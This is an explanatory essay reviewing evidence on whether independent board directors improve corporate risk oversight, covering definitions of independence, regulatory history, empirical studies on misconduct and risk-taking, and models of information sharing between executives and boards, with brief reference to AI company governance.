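# Do Independent Directors Improve Corporate Risk Oversight? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Companies

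## What an independent director is and why one might judge risk better

An independent director is a member of a company's board who does not work for the company and has no material business tie to it. Independent directors hold 86% of board seats at the large American companies in the S&P 500, according to the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart (2025). Stock exchanges require listed companies to have them, American bank regulators want one to chair a large bank's risk committee, and a few artificial-intelligence companies have given a say to overseers who own no part of the business. These practices are based on the belief that someone who does not depend on a company's executives will judge a dangerous decision better than the executives will.

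### What a board does

A board of directors oversees a company's executives on behalf of its shareholders. It hires the chief executive, sets his pay, approves the accounts and the largest deals, and replaces him if he fails. Directors who are not executives do this part-time.

Directors monitor executives and advise them. Monitoring means checking the executives' work, for example by asking why a target slipped or who approved a contract. Advising means helping them make decisions, as when a retired airline boss tells a younger one how to handle a fuel shock. One person can find it hard to do both well, because advising requires the executives' confidence, which a monitor must be willing to lose. In *Setting the Record Straight*, an analysis of the legal categories of director, Clarke (2006) asks why an adviser would need to be independent when the company could hire a consultant.

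Managers and the board split the handling of risk in a similar way. Managers do the risk management, which at a drug company includes running the trials, logging bad reactions and shutting the plant when a batch fails. The board is responsible for risk oversight. It approves how much risk the company takes and checks that the executives stay within that limit. Directors learn about the risks mostly from reports that the managers write.

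A committee of the existing board nominates directors and shareholders vote on them, usually with only one nominee per seat. According to Spencer Stuart, 88% of S&P 500 boards require a nominee to win a majority of the votes cast, up from 56% seventeen years earlier. The new directors are much alike. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) counts 364 new independent directors, with an average age of 60. CEOs make up 37% of them, and 54% of the group have retired.

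In the nineteenth century, companies generally did not pay directors, on the theory that a large shareholder had enough reason to protect his own investment. Directors of S&P 500 companies now receive an average of $336,352 a year, 59% of it in stock and 36% in cash, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025). Few directors are still paid in stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a price fixed today. The Forum's *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles* found only two companies in its sample that had granted directors any in the last year. Executives still often hold options, and this difference is important.

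### Four things people mean by "independent"

Writers on boards use several distinct terms interchangeably. An outside director is not an employee of the company. An independent director, as stock exchanges define the term, also has no material relationship with the company. A disinterested director has no personal financial stake in a particular decision. A no-equity overseer holds no shares, options or other claim on the company's value.

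The differences between definitions of independence have consequences. Under one federal securities rule, a committee of "non-employee directors" may exempt certain trades by insiders from a law that lets the company recover their short-term profits. Clarke points out that the definition would allow the trader, or the trader's spouse, to sit on the committee. Every member could be independent of management and still have a personal stake in approving the trade.

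Independence is a continuing status that the board grants. Under New York Stock Exchange rules (NYSE, 2026), a director counts as independent only if the board "affirmatively determines" that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Courts decide whether a director is disinterested, and they do so after the fact, one transaction at a time. These are mostly Delaware courts, because many American companies are incorporated there. Mutual funds have their own legal definition of an independent director.

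Rule-makers disagree mainly about share ownership. The NYSE told regulators that it cared about independence from management, so even a significant shareholding did not by itself disqualify a director. Chinese regulators decided in 2001 that anyone with 1% of the shares could not count as independent. If a director's job is to defend shareholders against managers, the more shares she owns the better, but if it is to judge without any financial interest in the company, her shares are a problem.

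Four hard cases show how far the labels come apart.

| | Outside? | Independent under exchange rules? | Disinterested? | No equity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director who takes her pay in stock | Yes | Yes | Not strictly, if the vote moves the share price | No |
| Retired head of a supplier | Yes | Usually | Depends on what he still owns | Possibly |
| Friend of the chief executive | Yes | Usually | Yes, as far as money goes | Possibly |
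| Unpaid trustee | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

A court would normally treat the director with stock as disinterested, because she gains only what every other shareholder gains. But she is not disinterested in the literal sense, since she gets richer if the launch succeeds.

A director who has retired from a supplier can qualify as independent even if the company still buys from it. The NYSE's limit on payments between the two companies applies to a director's current employer, so it no longer applies once he leaves the supplier, though the board must still find that no material relationship remains. If he kept his shares in the supplier, he has a financial stake in any vote on whether to replace it.

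Lawyers disagree about whether a friend of the chief executive can be an independent director. The NYSE's test concerns relationships with the company, and a friendship with the person who runs it is not obviously one. In 2003 a Delaware judge refused to accept that two Stanford professors on the board of Oracle, the software company, could impartially investigate fellow directors who had their own ties to Stanford. Clarke notes that the professors would have passed any existing objective test. A year later the state's Supreme Court held, in a different case, that friendship alone was not enough to cast doubt on a director. In 2025 Delaware's legislature moved closer to the exchanges' approach. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under exchange rules, courts now start from a strong presumption that she is disinterested in any deal to which she is not a party.

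That presumption relies heavily on the exchange rules. At WorldCom, the telecoms company that collapsed in an accounting fraud in 2002, the heads of the audit and pay committees both met the definitions of independence at the time. According to the court-appointed monitor's report, which Clarke cites, both had done business with the chief executive for years and seemed more attentive to his wishes than to the shareholders' interests.

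American company law has occasionally allowed overseers who hold no equity in the company. In 1990 a Delaware court considered a family-controlled company whose charter required independent directors and forbade them to own its stock. The court found the clause unusual but lawful. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect directors of the AI company but hold no equity in it, are a recent example.

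### How outsiders came to fill the boards

In *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, the legal scholar Gordon (2007) estimates that in 1950 company insiders held 49% of the seats on large American boards, "affiliated" outsiders such as the company's banker or lawyer held 26%, and independent directors held 22%. By 2005 these shares were 15%, 11% and 74%. He combined studies that used different samples and definitions, and for the years before 1970 he had to assume that outsiders were split between affiliated and independent directors as they were in 1970. He thinks this overstates the early share of independents, so the true shift was probably larger.

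The phrase "independent director" dates from the 1970s. Until then people spoke of inside and outside directors, and in 1962 the NYSE counted any director who wasn't part of management as an outsider. Then the Penn Central railroad failed, investigators uncovered widespread corporate bribery and illegal campaign contributions, and reformers began to ask for boards that would monitor management rather than advise it. A federal survey in 1978–79 found that nearly 30% of directors labeled "outside" had business or other ties to the company.

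The next change followed the fraud at Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, bars them from taking consulting fees, and gives the committee sole authority to hire and fire the outside auditor. The stock exchanges also required a majority of the whole board to be independent. The NYSE told the SEC, the federal securities regulator, that its proposal was meant to help restore investor confidence. The exchange now also states in its manual that the majority rule "will increase the quality of board oversight". However, Enron's own audit committee consisted entirely of independent directors and was chaired by an accounting professor.

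Those reforms focused on honest accounting. Rules on risk oversight followed the financial crisis of 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Federal Reserve to require risk committees at large bank holding companies. Under the Fed's 2014 rules, an independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. Spencer Stuart reports that twenty-five years ago, no S&P 500 board had a committee dedicated to risk.

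Gordon thinks independent directors spread because American business came to treat the share price as the measure of success, and independents, who care less than insiders about management's own vision, were well suited to hold executives to it. He does not think they spread because they made individual companies perform better, and he found no convincing evidence that they did. If he is right, independent directors became common to serve shareholders, and protecting other people would be a new job for them.

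### The argument in five premises

The case for putting independent people in charge of risk oversight is seldom set out in full. It needs at least these claims:

1. Independent overseers are less biased about the risk than executives are.
2. They learn enough about it to judge.
3. They have a reason to act on what they learn.
4. They have the power to act.
5. The risk they attend to is the one that matters.

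The argument holds only if all five conditions are met. An unbiased director who never sees the failed test approves the launch. One who sees it but has nothing to gain by objecting may let it pass, and one who does object can be outvoted or lose her seat. A director who meets the other four conditions can still focus on protecting the share price when the people at risk own no shares.

None of the five is obvious. Executives' bias, for example, could run in either direction. Having bonuses, options and years of their own work riding on a project could make them reckless. But a chief executive also has most of his wealth and his career tied up in one company, and *A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives* describes this as a reason for him to be more cautious than outside shareholders, who can spread their money across companies. An independent director who corrects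 excessive caution pushes the company to take more risk.

The premises also conflict with one another. A director who has dealt with a company for years knows how it works but also has friends there. Taking away her shares removes a source of bias, but it also gives her less reason to spend time reading the file. Clarke, who complains that nobody has a serious theory of what motivates independent directors, says it is hard to see why people with no ties to the managers or the company's fortunes would act in any predictable way, beyond avoiding obvious illegality. He adds that directors whose job is to inform on a company will hear much less, and that a director without security of tenure tends to answer to whoever appointed her. Later research addresses each of these points, with mixed results.

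### Three votes on one launch

Suppose a company worth $10 billion, with 100 million shares at $100 each, wants to launch a product. The estimated chances are 99% for success, which would raise the share price to $105, and 1% for a disaster that would bankrupt the company and do $100 billion of harm to strangers, who would never be compensated. Three people each have a vote on the launch, and for now each considers only the money.

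The executive holds options to buy a million shares at $100. Success makes them worth $5 million. Disaster makes them worth nothing, which is also what he would get by exercising them today. His expected gain is $4.95 million, and he would still come out ahead if the chance of disaster were 50%. Nothing short of certain ruin turns his options against the launch. (Real executives also have salaries, shares and reputations to lose, which is why few behave quite like this.)

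The independent director owns 10,000 shares worth $1 million, roughly five years of average stock pay. The launch gives her a 99% chance of gaining $50,000 and a 1% chance of losing all $1 million. Her expected gain is $39,500, so she also votes yes. Unlike the executive, she would expect to lose money if the risk of disaster were above about 4.8%.

The unpaid trustee has no financial reason to approve or refuse the launch, so the decision depends on what the trustee takes the job to be. If the trustee counts the effects on strangers, the launch has an expected benefit of $495 million and an expected cost of $1.1 billion, and the trustee should refuse at any risk above about 0.45%.

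So the launch goes ahead, two votes to one. The director is less biased than the executive, but at a 1% risk she still votes the same way. At 6% she would vote no, if she knew the risk was that high. The number in the file came from the executive's staff, so her vote is only as good as what she can learn for herself. For the trustee's "no" to stop the launch, someone with nothing at stake has to read the file closely enough to object, and has to have a veto. The trustee also has to see the $100 billion as part of the job. A trustee who understands the job as looking after the shareholders will make the same calculation as the director and vote yes.

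## Board independence, misconduct and risk-taking in ordinary companies

Since at least the early 1980s, researchers have tested whether companies with a higher share of independent directors earn more, break the law less or take fewer risks, usually by comparing a few hundred or a few thousand listed companies. These comparisons cannot by themselves show that independent directors caused the differences, because companies choose their directors, often for reasons connected with the results that the researchers want to explain. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and it causes much of the disagreement about independent boards.

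### How a useful board can look harmful

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are in risky businesses and have a 20% chance of a large loss in a given year, and 100 are in safe businesses and have a 5% chance. Independent boards cut the chance of a large loss by a quarter, to 15% for a risky company and 3.75% for a safe one. Investors worry more about the risky companies and press them harder to have independent boards, so 80 of the risky companies have one, compared with only 20 of the safe ones.

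| | Independent board | Other board |
|---|---|---|
| Risky companies | 80 companies, 12 losses (15%) | 20 companies, 4 losses (20%) |
| Safe companies | 20 companies, 0.75 losses (3.75%) | 80 companies, 4 losses (5%) |
| All companies | 100 companies, 12.75 losses (12.75%) | 100 companies, 8 losses (8%) |

Every independent board in the table lowered its company's risk, but a researcher who sees only the bottom row will conclude that independent boards make large losses about 60% more common.

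This mistake can also make independence look more effective than it is. Suppose independence has no effect on risk, but 80 of the safe companies adopt it because it looks respectable, while only 20 of the risky ones do. Then 8% of the companies with independent boards have a large loss, against 17% of the others, so independence appears to cut the risk by more than half.

If the researcher knew how risky each company was, she could compare companies of similar risk and get the right answer. Studies attempt this by adjusting for size, industry, debt and profitability, but databases leave out some of what makes a company risky. The people who choose the board may know that the main plant is ageing badly or that the chief executive cuts corners, and may choose directors with that in mind.

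Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, gave a more specific account of how companies end up with the boards they have. It rests on a model they published in 1998. A chief executive runs the company for a while, and the directors learn something about his ability from the results. He and the directors then negotiate over his pay and the board's independence. He wants a friendlier board, and they want to keep their independence. Excellent results make him hard to replace, so he gets much of what he wants, while poor results leave him little to bargain with. Afterwards the directors decide whether to make the effort to learn more about him, which a more independent board is more willing to do, and whether to fire him.

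The model implies that companies add independent directors after bad results, and that a board becomes less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays. Hermalin and Weisbach reported strong evidence for both. A snapshot of many companies will therefore tend to show independent directors where things have recently gone wrong and friendlier boards where things have gone well, which makes independence look worse than it is.

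Whether board structure causes company performance also matters for policy. Companies with smaller boards are more profitable. If small boards cause the profits, a legal cap on board size might help. But if some other factor produces both, Hermalin and Weisbach wrote, a cap would be "at best useless and possibly counterproductive". In a later survey, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2010) suggested reading many board studies as joint statements about how companies select directors and what those directors then do. Few of the main findings in this field separate the two.

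### Profits

The oldest question is whether companies with more outside directors make more money, and in simple comparisons they don't make noticeably more. Hermalin and Weisbach listed five studies, published between 1983 and 2000, that compared the share of outside directors with accounting profits. None found a significant relationship. Bhagat and Black's 2000 study, the broadest of the five, also tested Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets, which should reflect any value that good governance adds. It found no link there, or with share returns and profits over longer periods.

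Board independence can matter even if a study finds no effect. If each company has already picked the mix of insiders and outsiders that suits it, comparing companies will show no difference, even though a company forced to take the wrong mix might suffer. Similarly, people who wear glasses see about as well as people who don't, even though glasses work. And if companies add independent directors after bad years, those years could mask some real benefit.

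According to Hermalin and Weisbach, boards with more outside directors make different, and arguably better, decisions about acquisitions, executive pay, defenses against hostile takeovers and replacing the chief executive. Weisbach's 1988 study found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results when outsiders dominated the board. These decisions are infrequent, and their effect on profits may be too small to detect among everything else that affects earnings.

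Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also find little consistent link between board independence and performance. *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* (2023), which covers 86 articles and 40 countries, notes that neither individual studies nor earlier meta-analyses have found a substantial link. It finds that the link is stronger in countries with stronger informal institutions, and that these matter more than formal ones. *Independent Directors and Organizational Performance* (2019) combined 126 samples and found a positive effect on accounting profits but a negative one on market-based measures. The effects in its six largest samples, each with more than 10,000 observations, were small and mixed, ranging from −0.09 to 0.128.

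Pooling studies reduces their noise but does not remove a bias they share. If a hundred researchers each drew a sample from the 200 invented companies, a meta-analysis of their work would estimate very precisely, but wrongly, that independent boards make losses more common.

Some economists reject the pessimistic reading mainly because of endogeneity. *A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives* attributes the older null results to it, and reports that newer, better-designed studies find that independent boards raise performance and company value. One group of those studies looks at directors who sit on several boards. When a crisis at one company takes up an independent director's time, performance falls significantly at the director's other companies, while distraction among affiliated directors has no such effect. That is hard to explain if independent directors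 do nothing. But the finding is about whether a particular director is paying attention, so it doesn't show that a board with nine independent directors will do better than one with seven.

### Misconduct

Profit depends on products, competitors and luck, most of which directors can't control. Watching for lawbreaking is closer to a monitor's job, so any effect of independence should be easier to see in misconduct than in profit.

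*Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 135 studies from more than 20 countries. The studies cover almost 80,000 companies, according to White, who described the work for Lehigh University, where two of the researchers teach. The paper defines misconduct as acts that deceive or swindle investors or other stakeholders, including accounting fraud, price-fixing, breaches of regulation, and legal conduct that people consider wrong.

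Neville and colleagues found that, overall, greater board independence was associated with less misconduct. This held for all three forms of independence they compared: having more independent directors on the whole board, having them on the audit committee, and separating the jobs of chief executive and board chair. Audit committee independence had the strongest association.

The audit committee might matter most because it has a defined job, which covers the accounts, legal compliance and often risk management. Its members also deal directly with the outside auditor, which gives them at least one source of information independent of the executives. An independent director on the full board may have neither a specific task nor such a source.

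An independent board or a separate chair did less to limit misconduct in countries where corruption is common, but audit committee independence was associated with less misconduct in every country studied. Corinne Post, one of the four researchers, wrote for the Lehigh College of Business that the extent of this surprised the team. Perhaps directors who are independent on paper share the local view of what is normal. Or weak enforcement may leave so much misconduct unrecorded that researchers can't see what boards prevent.

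The effect is small, however. Post described the link between independence and misconduct as about twice as large as the link others have found between independence and performance, which is close to zero. Even if the correlation with performance were 0.05, a generous assumption, the correlation with misconduct would be 0.10, which accounts for 1% of the variation in misconduct between companies. That might still matter to a regulator who oversees thousands of companies, but counting a particular company's independent directors would help very little in predicting whether it will commit misconduct.

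At least one large study, however, found that companies with a higher share of independent directors had more violations and paid larger penalties. *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct* (Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski, 2022) matched board data for 2,844 American non-financial companies with Violation Tracker, a database of penalties imposed by federal and state authorities. The data cover 24,355 violations between 2007 and 2020, most of them concerning workplace safety, the environment or employment. The pattern held when the researchers measured violations one, two and three years after they measured the board.

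The association is statistically solid but not large. Based on the researchers' coefficients, an increase in board independence from 75% to 88%, which moves a company from the bottom quarter of the sample to the top quarter, is associated with about 5% more violations.

Eugster and colleagues conclude that board independence is ineffective at curbing misconduct, but their data can't support that conclusion. Measuring violations a year or two after the board rules out some forms of reverse causation, but a company in a dangerous industry is still in it two years later. In the invented example, the risky companies would keep having more losses every year, and their boards would still appear to be the cause. The researchers adjusted for industry and size and repeated the analysis on matched samples. Neither step accounts for differences within an industry that only the company knows about.

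Another difficulty is that Violation Tracker gives the date of the penalty, which may come years after the offense. A company that gets caught, appoints new independent directors and then pays its fine will appear in the data as having an independent board and a violation. Eugster and colleagues also found more violations at companies with a board committee on social responsibility, and they suggest that companies in trouble set up such committees in response. The same could be true of independent directors.

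The results by type of offense fit the idea that much of the link comes from the kind of business a company is in. The association between independence and penalties was strongest for environmental and safety violations, and there was no detectable association for financial ones. Heavy industry gets inspected for pollution and accidents, and a mine or refinery will collect penalties that a software company never will. (There were only 151 financial violations in the data, though, so a real link there would be hard to detect.)

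Eugster and colleagues agree with the meta-analysis on audit committees. Companies whose audit committees had a higher share of independent members had fewer violations and smaller penalties, and those whose committees met more often also had fewer violations. However, American law required listed companies' audit committees to be fully independent throughout the period. The variation in independence must therefore come from companies with exemptions or from a database that defines independence more strictly than the exchanges do, and the companies with less independent committees may be unusual in other ways.

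### Risk-taking

A company can take large risks without breaking any law, so less misconduct doesn't necessarily mean less risk. Executives can also be too cautious or too bold, so independent directors could either increase or reduce risk-taking.

To address endogeneity, several researchers have used the reforms that followed Enron as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes boards for reasons unrelated to the companies' prospects. Some companies already had the independent majority that the new listing rules required, while others had to find new directors.

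Suppose a law makes the 100 invented companies without independent boards adopt them. Their expected losses fall from 8 a year to 6, the one-quarter cut that the simple comparison missed. Researchers then subtract any change over the same period at the companies that already complied, which removes the effect of a recession or calm market that affected all the companies. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

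Jiraporn and Lee (2018), in *How do Independent Directors Influence Corporate Risk‐Taking?*, measured risk by volatility, or how much a company's share price moves from day to day. At companies that had to add independent directors, total volatility fell by 24.87% relative to companies that did not. Firm-specific volatility, which excludes movements shared with the market, fell by 12.60%. In a 2017 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, they interpreted this as a sign that managers tend to take too much risk and that closer monitoring restrains them. They also described the effect as causal.

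These effects are large, but there are reasons to be careful with them. The companies that still had insider majorities in 2002 had held out against a fifty-year trend, so they were not typical. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also did more than change boards, since it made chief executives personally certify their accounts and tightened internal controls. If those changes affected companies with weak boards more, the method would wrongly attribute their effect to independent directors.

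If firm-specific volatility fell by only half as much as total volatility in percentage terms, the part that moves with the market must have fallen by more than either. Directors have some influence over that part, for example through how much the company borrows. But markets became much calmer in the years after 2002, and if the affected companies were already more sensitive to the market, their volatility would have fallen more than other companies' without any help from their directors.

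Share-price volatility can also miss serious risks. A company with a badly maintained chemical plant may have a very steady share price until the plant explodes. Jiraporn and Lee's result, even if entirely correct, would mainly concern companies like a biotech whose share price jumps with every trial result.

Jiraporn and Lee's result is difficult to reconcile with that of a later study they co-wrote (Chatjuthamard, Kijkasiwat et al., 2023). They and their colleagues used a regulatory change in a similar way to study customer concentration, which is high when a company sells most of its output to a few buyers. High concentration is risky because losing one buyer can ruin the company. They found that a majority of independent directors raised customer concentration by between 12.98% and 32.43%. Their explanation is that managers prefer to spread sales too widely because they fear for their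 jobs, and that independent directors move the company closer to the level of risk that suits shareholders.

Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but together they can account for either result. If risk falls after independent directors arrive, the explanation is that managers had been reckless, and if it rises, that they had been timid. To test the theory, a researcher would need to know beforehand which companies were taking too much risk and which too little, and then check whether independent directors reduced risk in the first group and increased it in the second. *A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives* mentions one study that comes close to this. It found that in companies with overly aggressive chief executives, more gender diversity among the independent directors reduced risk-taking and improved performance. However, that finding is about the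 makeup of the independent directors rather than their number.

Other work on the same reforms suggests that the effect of independent directors varies a lot between companies. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found that outside directors helped or hurt performance depending on how hard it was for them to learn about the company. Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2020), in *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?*, found that companies forced to add independent directors cut back on social responsibility. In banks, where excessive risk can bring down other institutions, the record from 2008 gives little support to the idea that independent boards are more cautious.

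### Share prices after a director's sudden death

Laws that change many boards at once also tend to change other things. *The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) instead uses directors' sudden deaths, which affect one board at a time and which no company chooses. If investors value an independent director, the share price should fall when they learn of the director's death.

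The method is easiest to follow in an early draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen's *The Value of Independent Directors* (2008). They found 698 director deaths in news reports and company filings, and kept the 270 that were sudden, mostly from heart attacks, strokes and accidents. They excluded deaths from cancer or after surgery because investors who knew that a director was ill would already have adjusted the share price. For each company, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market and used this to predict how the price would otherwise have changed around the date of the death. The difference between the actual and predicted change is the abnormal return. They included the days just after the death because the news took about three days on average to come out.

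The published study has a slightly smaller sample of 229 sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007, including 108 deaths of independent directors. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director's death, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011). The average company in the study was worth about $4 billion, so this is a loss of roughly $35 million per director.

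When an independent director died, the share price fell 0.16 percentage points less for each year the director had served. It fell 1.8 points less if the current chief executive had appointed the director, enough to offset the average drop. The loss was larger when the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote between insiders and outsiders, and when the board already had few outsiders. So investors seem to put little value on directors who meet the legal definition of independence but owe their seats to the chief executive they are supposed to monitor.

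Those last results are also evidence against the idea that more independence is always better. An extra independent director appears to be worth most on boards that have few, and Nguyen and Nielsen warned against concluding that companies should keep adding them. Boards also need some insiders, who know things that outsiders don't.

Some of the price drop after an independent director's death probably comes from losing an experienced person and having to find another, rather than from losing independence. In the 2008 draft, share prices also fell after the deaths of inside directors, by 0.53% over four days, compared with 0.87% for independent ones, though the drop for insiders wasn't statistically significant. Nguyen and Nielsen tried to account for this by adjusting for directors' education and, in the published study, for other qualities that directors carry from board to board. They still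 found that independence had value.

Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021) narrowed this finding in *Powerful Independent Directors*. In their data, share value fell significantly only after the sudden deaths of powerful independent directors, meaning well-connected ones. Companies with powerful independent directors also made fewer bad acquisitions and held their chief executives more accountable. Fogel and colleagues think well-connected directors either hear more or are harder for a chief executive to ignore. If they are right, independent directors without those advantages add little that investors can see, and many directors appointed to satisfy listing rules may lack them.

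A director's death can also affect a company in ways unrelated to oversight. According to McKnight's Senior Living, Rice University researchers studied 296 deaths of independent directors between 2002 and 2012 and found that the companies went on to make almost 4% fewer acquisitions than companies that hadn't lost a director. The researchers suggest that the death may remind the chief executive of his own mortality. If investors foresee this change, some of the share price movement after a director's death reflects the executive's state of mind rather than the loss of oversight.

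Even taken at face value, the sudden-death studies measure a director's value to shareholders, not the director's effect on risk. The share price could fall just as far whether the director who died had been urging a timid chief executive to take more risk or restraining a reckless one. The studies also mostly cover directors whom companies chose themselves, and directors required by law may be worth less. A 2021 thesis, *Essays on the Value of CEOs and Directors*, describes the direct evidence on that question as "scant".

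The studies support a modest link between independence and less misconduct, most convincingly for the audit committee, but there is real doubt about how much of that link is causal. They do not settle whether independent directors make a company take less risk, because the best-designed studies disagree on the direction and the measures they use would miss a rare disaster. Almost all of this research also relies on outside data, comparing counts of directors with prices or penalties. When a board fails to reduce a risk, such data cannot show whether its members considered the danger and accepted it or never heard about it.

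## What independent directors know compared with executives

An independent director usually knows less about a company than the executives she oversees, partly because she spends less time on it. If she spends 250 hours a year on the company and the chief executive spends 3,000, he has twelve times as long to find problems, and he has probably worked there for years. She also depends on papers that managers write, so the people she is checking decide most of what she reads. She may not know the industry either. A retired banker on the board of a drug company can follow the accounts but may not notice that a trial was too short to catch a slow-acting side effect.

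These problems make each other worse. A director who doesn't know the industry won't notice that a test result is missing from the file, and one with little time won't go looking for it.

### Why a stricter board may learn less

What the board reads also depends on what the chief executive gains by telling it the truth. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a model of a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he tells the directors more, he gets better advice, but they also monitor him more closely. In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) set out the model in these steps:

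1. Shareholders choose a board whose independence, I, lies between 0 and 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to confront the chief executive.
2. The company has to choose one project. The chief executive knows which set of options is worth investigating. Sometimes the directors know too, but sometimes only he does.
3. He decides whether to tell them. If he does, they investigate and learn which project is best for shareholders. If he doesn't, and they haven't found out for themselves, they learn nothing useful.
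4. The directors decide how hard to monitor him, which determines the chance that they overrule him and choose the project themselves.
5. If they don't overrule him, they give him advice and he chooses. His favorite project differs from the shareholders' best one by an amount g, and staying in control is worth b to him.

A board that knows more has more to gain by overruling him. If uninformed directors take over the decision, they remove his bias but still have to guess which project is best. Informed directors remove the bias and also pick the right project. In the model, the chance that they overrule him is I × g² if they are uninformed and I × (V + g²) if they are informed. V measures how uncertain he remains about the best project after hearing their advice. (Some uncertainty always remains, because directors keep their advice a little vague so that he can't use it to pursue his own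 favorite.)

Telling the board therefore raises his chance of being overruled by I × V, which grows with the board's independence. The value of the advice does not grow with it. If V₀ is his uncertainty without any informed advice, he tells the board what he knows only when

V₀ − V ≥ I × V × (b − V)

In this model, the CEO weighs the better advice he gets by informing the board against the risk of losing control. That risk is the extra chance of losing control multiplied by the harm it would do him, minus the benefit he gets when an informed board chooses well. Above a certain level of board independence, the risk outweighs the gain from advice and he tells the board nothing.

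Suppose a project is worth $100 million to shareholders if the chief executive chooses it alone and $102 million if an uninformed board chooses it. It is worth $110 million if he chooses it with good advice and $120 million if an informed board chooses it. He values good advice at $2 million and control of the choice at $10 million.

| | Friendly board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of overruling him if uninformed | 5% | 15% |
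| Chance of overruling him if informed | 20% | 60% |
| What telling the board costs him | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Does he tell it? | Yes | No |
| Expected value for shareholders | $112 million | $100.3 million |

The strict board would be worth $116 million to shareholders if it had the information, but the CEO won't share it, so shareholders do better here with the friendlier board.

The best board for shareholders depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. If he cares little, he will share information even with a fully independent board, so shareholders should choose one. If he cares somewhat more, they should choose the most independent board he will still share information with. If he cares so much that he would trust only a very weak board, they may as well choose a fully independent one and go without his information, unless the directors have almost no other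 way to learn about the company.

The model is about choosing business projects, where an executive wants the board's advice. Risk oversight may be harder. A chief executive who learns that a product has failed a safety test may not need advice, and the news gives directors a strong reason to overrule him. By the model's logic, he might hide the result even from a fairly friendly board.

Adams and Ferreira's model assumes that an executive can withhold information from the board without being punished. They defend this by arguing that directors with little time may not know what information they need, so they can't easily penalize an executive for leaving it out. Laws that force companies to report certain facts, or employees who can go directly to the board, would weaken the result.

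Companies can also separate advising from monitoring. In several European countries, companies have a management board and a separate supervisory board. An executive can be open with his advisers if they are not the people who might overrule him, so in the model, more independence does not harm shareholders under this system. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an American audit committee does part of the supervisory board's work. This may be one reason independence on that committee was most strongly linked to less misconduct.

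### When insiders should make the decision

*A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2008) starts from the fact that outsiders also know things that executives don't. A draft of the paper (Harris and Raviv, 2005) describes a company that has to choose its size. The best size depends on one fact that insiders know and another that outsiders can learn with effort. Insiders want the company to be larger than is best for shareholders. Neither side tells the other everything, because each expects the other to use the information for its own purposes.

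Suppose that the best size for a factory is 100, adjusted up or down by 10 for a reason that only insiders know and by 5 for a reason that only outsiders know. Insiders want the factory to be 6 larger than the best size, and the company's loss is the square of the error. If the two sides share no information and insiders choose the size, they will be wrong by either 11 or 1, for an average loss of 61. If outsiders choose, they will always be wrong by 10, for a loss of 100, so shareholders are better off letting the biased insiders decide. But if insiders want the factory to be 10 too large, their average loss is 125 and outsiders should decide.

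So the executives' bias has to be weighed against how much they know that others don't. In the earlier product launch example, the executive's bias was extreme, so under the model, outsiders would be the better choice even if they knew less.

Control of the board also affects how hard outsiders work to inform themselves. Outsiders who control the board can make decisions without learning much. Insiders who control it will delegate a decision only to informed outsiders, so outsiders may learn more when they have less power. Adding more outsiders can also reduce how much each one learns, because each feels less responsible for being informed.

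Outsiders who know very little can still be useful if they have a veto and most proposals are bad. Harris and Raviv describe experiments by Gillette and colleagues (2003) in which informed insiders wanted to approve every project, the average project lost money, and uninformed outsiders could veto any project. In the vast majority of cases, the groups approved only the good projects. Presumably, insiders who expect outsiders to block projects by default have a reason to be honest about which ones are good. The experiments don't cover the more common situation in which most proposals are good and a few are disastrous.

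### What happened when companies had to add outsiders

Harris and Raviv's model and others like it imply that outside directors should help companies that are easy to learn about and harm those that are not. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this in *When are outside directors effective?*, using companies that had to add outside directors after Enron. They found that performance improved when information about the company was easy to get and worsened when it was hard to get.

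An early draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, two years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 36% of the companies did not have a fully independent audit committee. The researchers used whether a company had such a committee in 2000 to predict how much its board would change by 2005, then compared the predicted change with the company's performance.

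To measure how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company, they built an index from three things: how many analysts forecast the company's earnings for investors, how accurate the forecasts were and how closely the analysts agreed with each other. They assumed that outsiders could learn more easily when each of these was higher.

In the draft, a 10% increase in outside directors, roughly what the law caused, had these effects between 2000 and 2005:

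| | Information cheap | Information expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | Up 2.9 points | Down 3.9 points |
| Tobin's Q | Up 19% | Down 31% |
| Share returns | Up 88% | Down 69% |

The draft shows no clear effect on performance without the split by information cost, because the gains and losses cancel out. This could explain why so many earlier studies found no clear effect.

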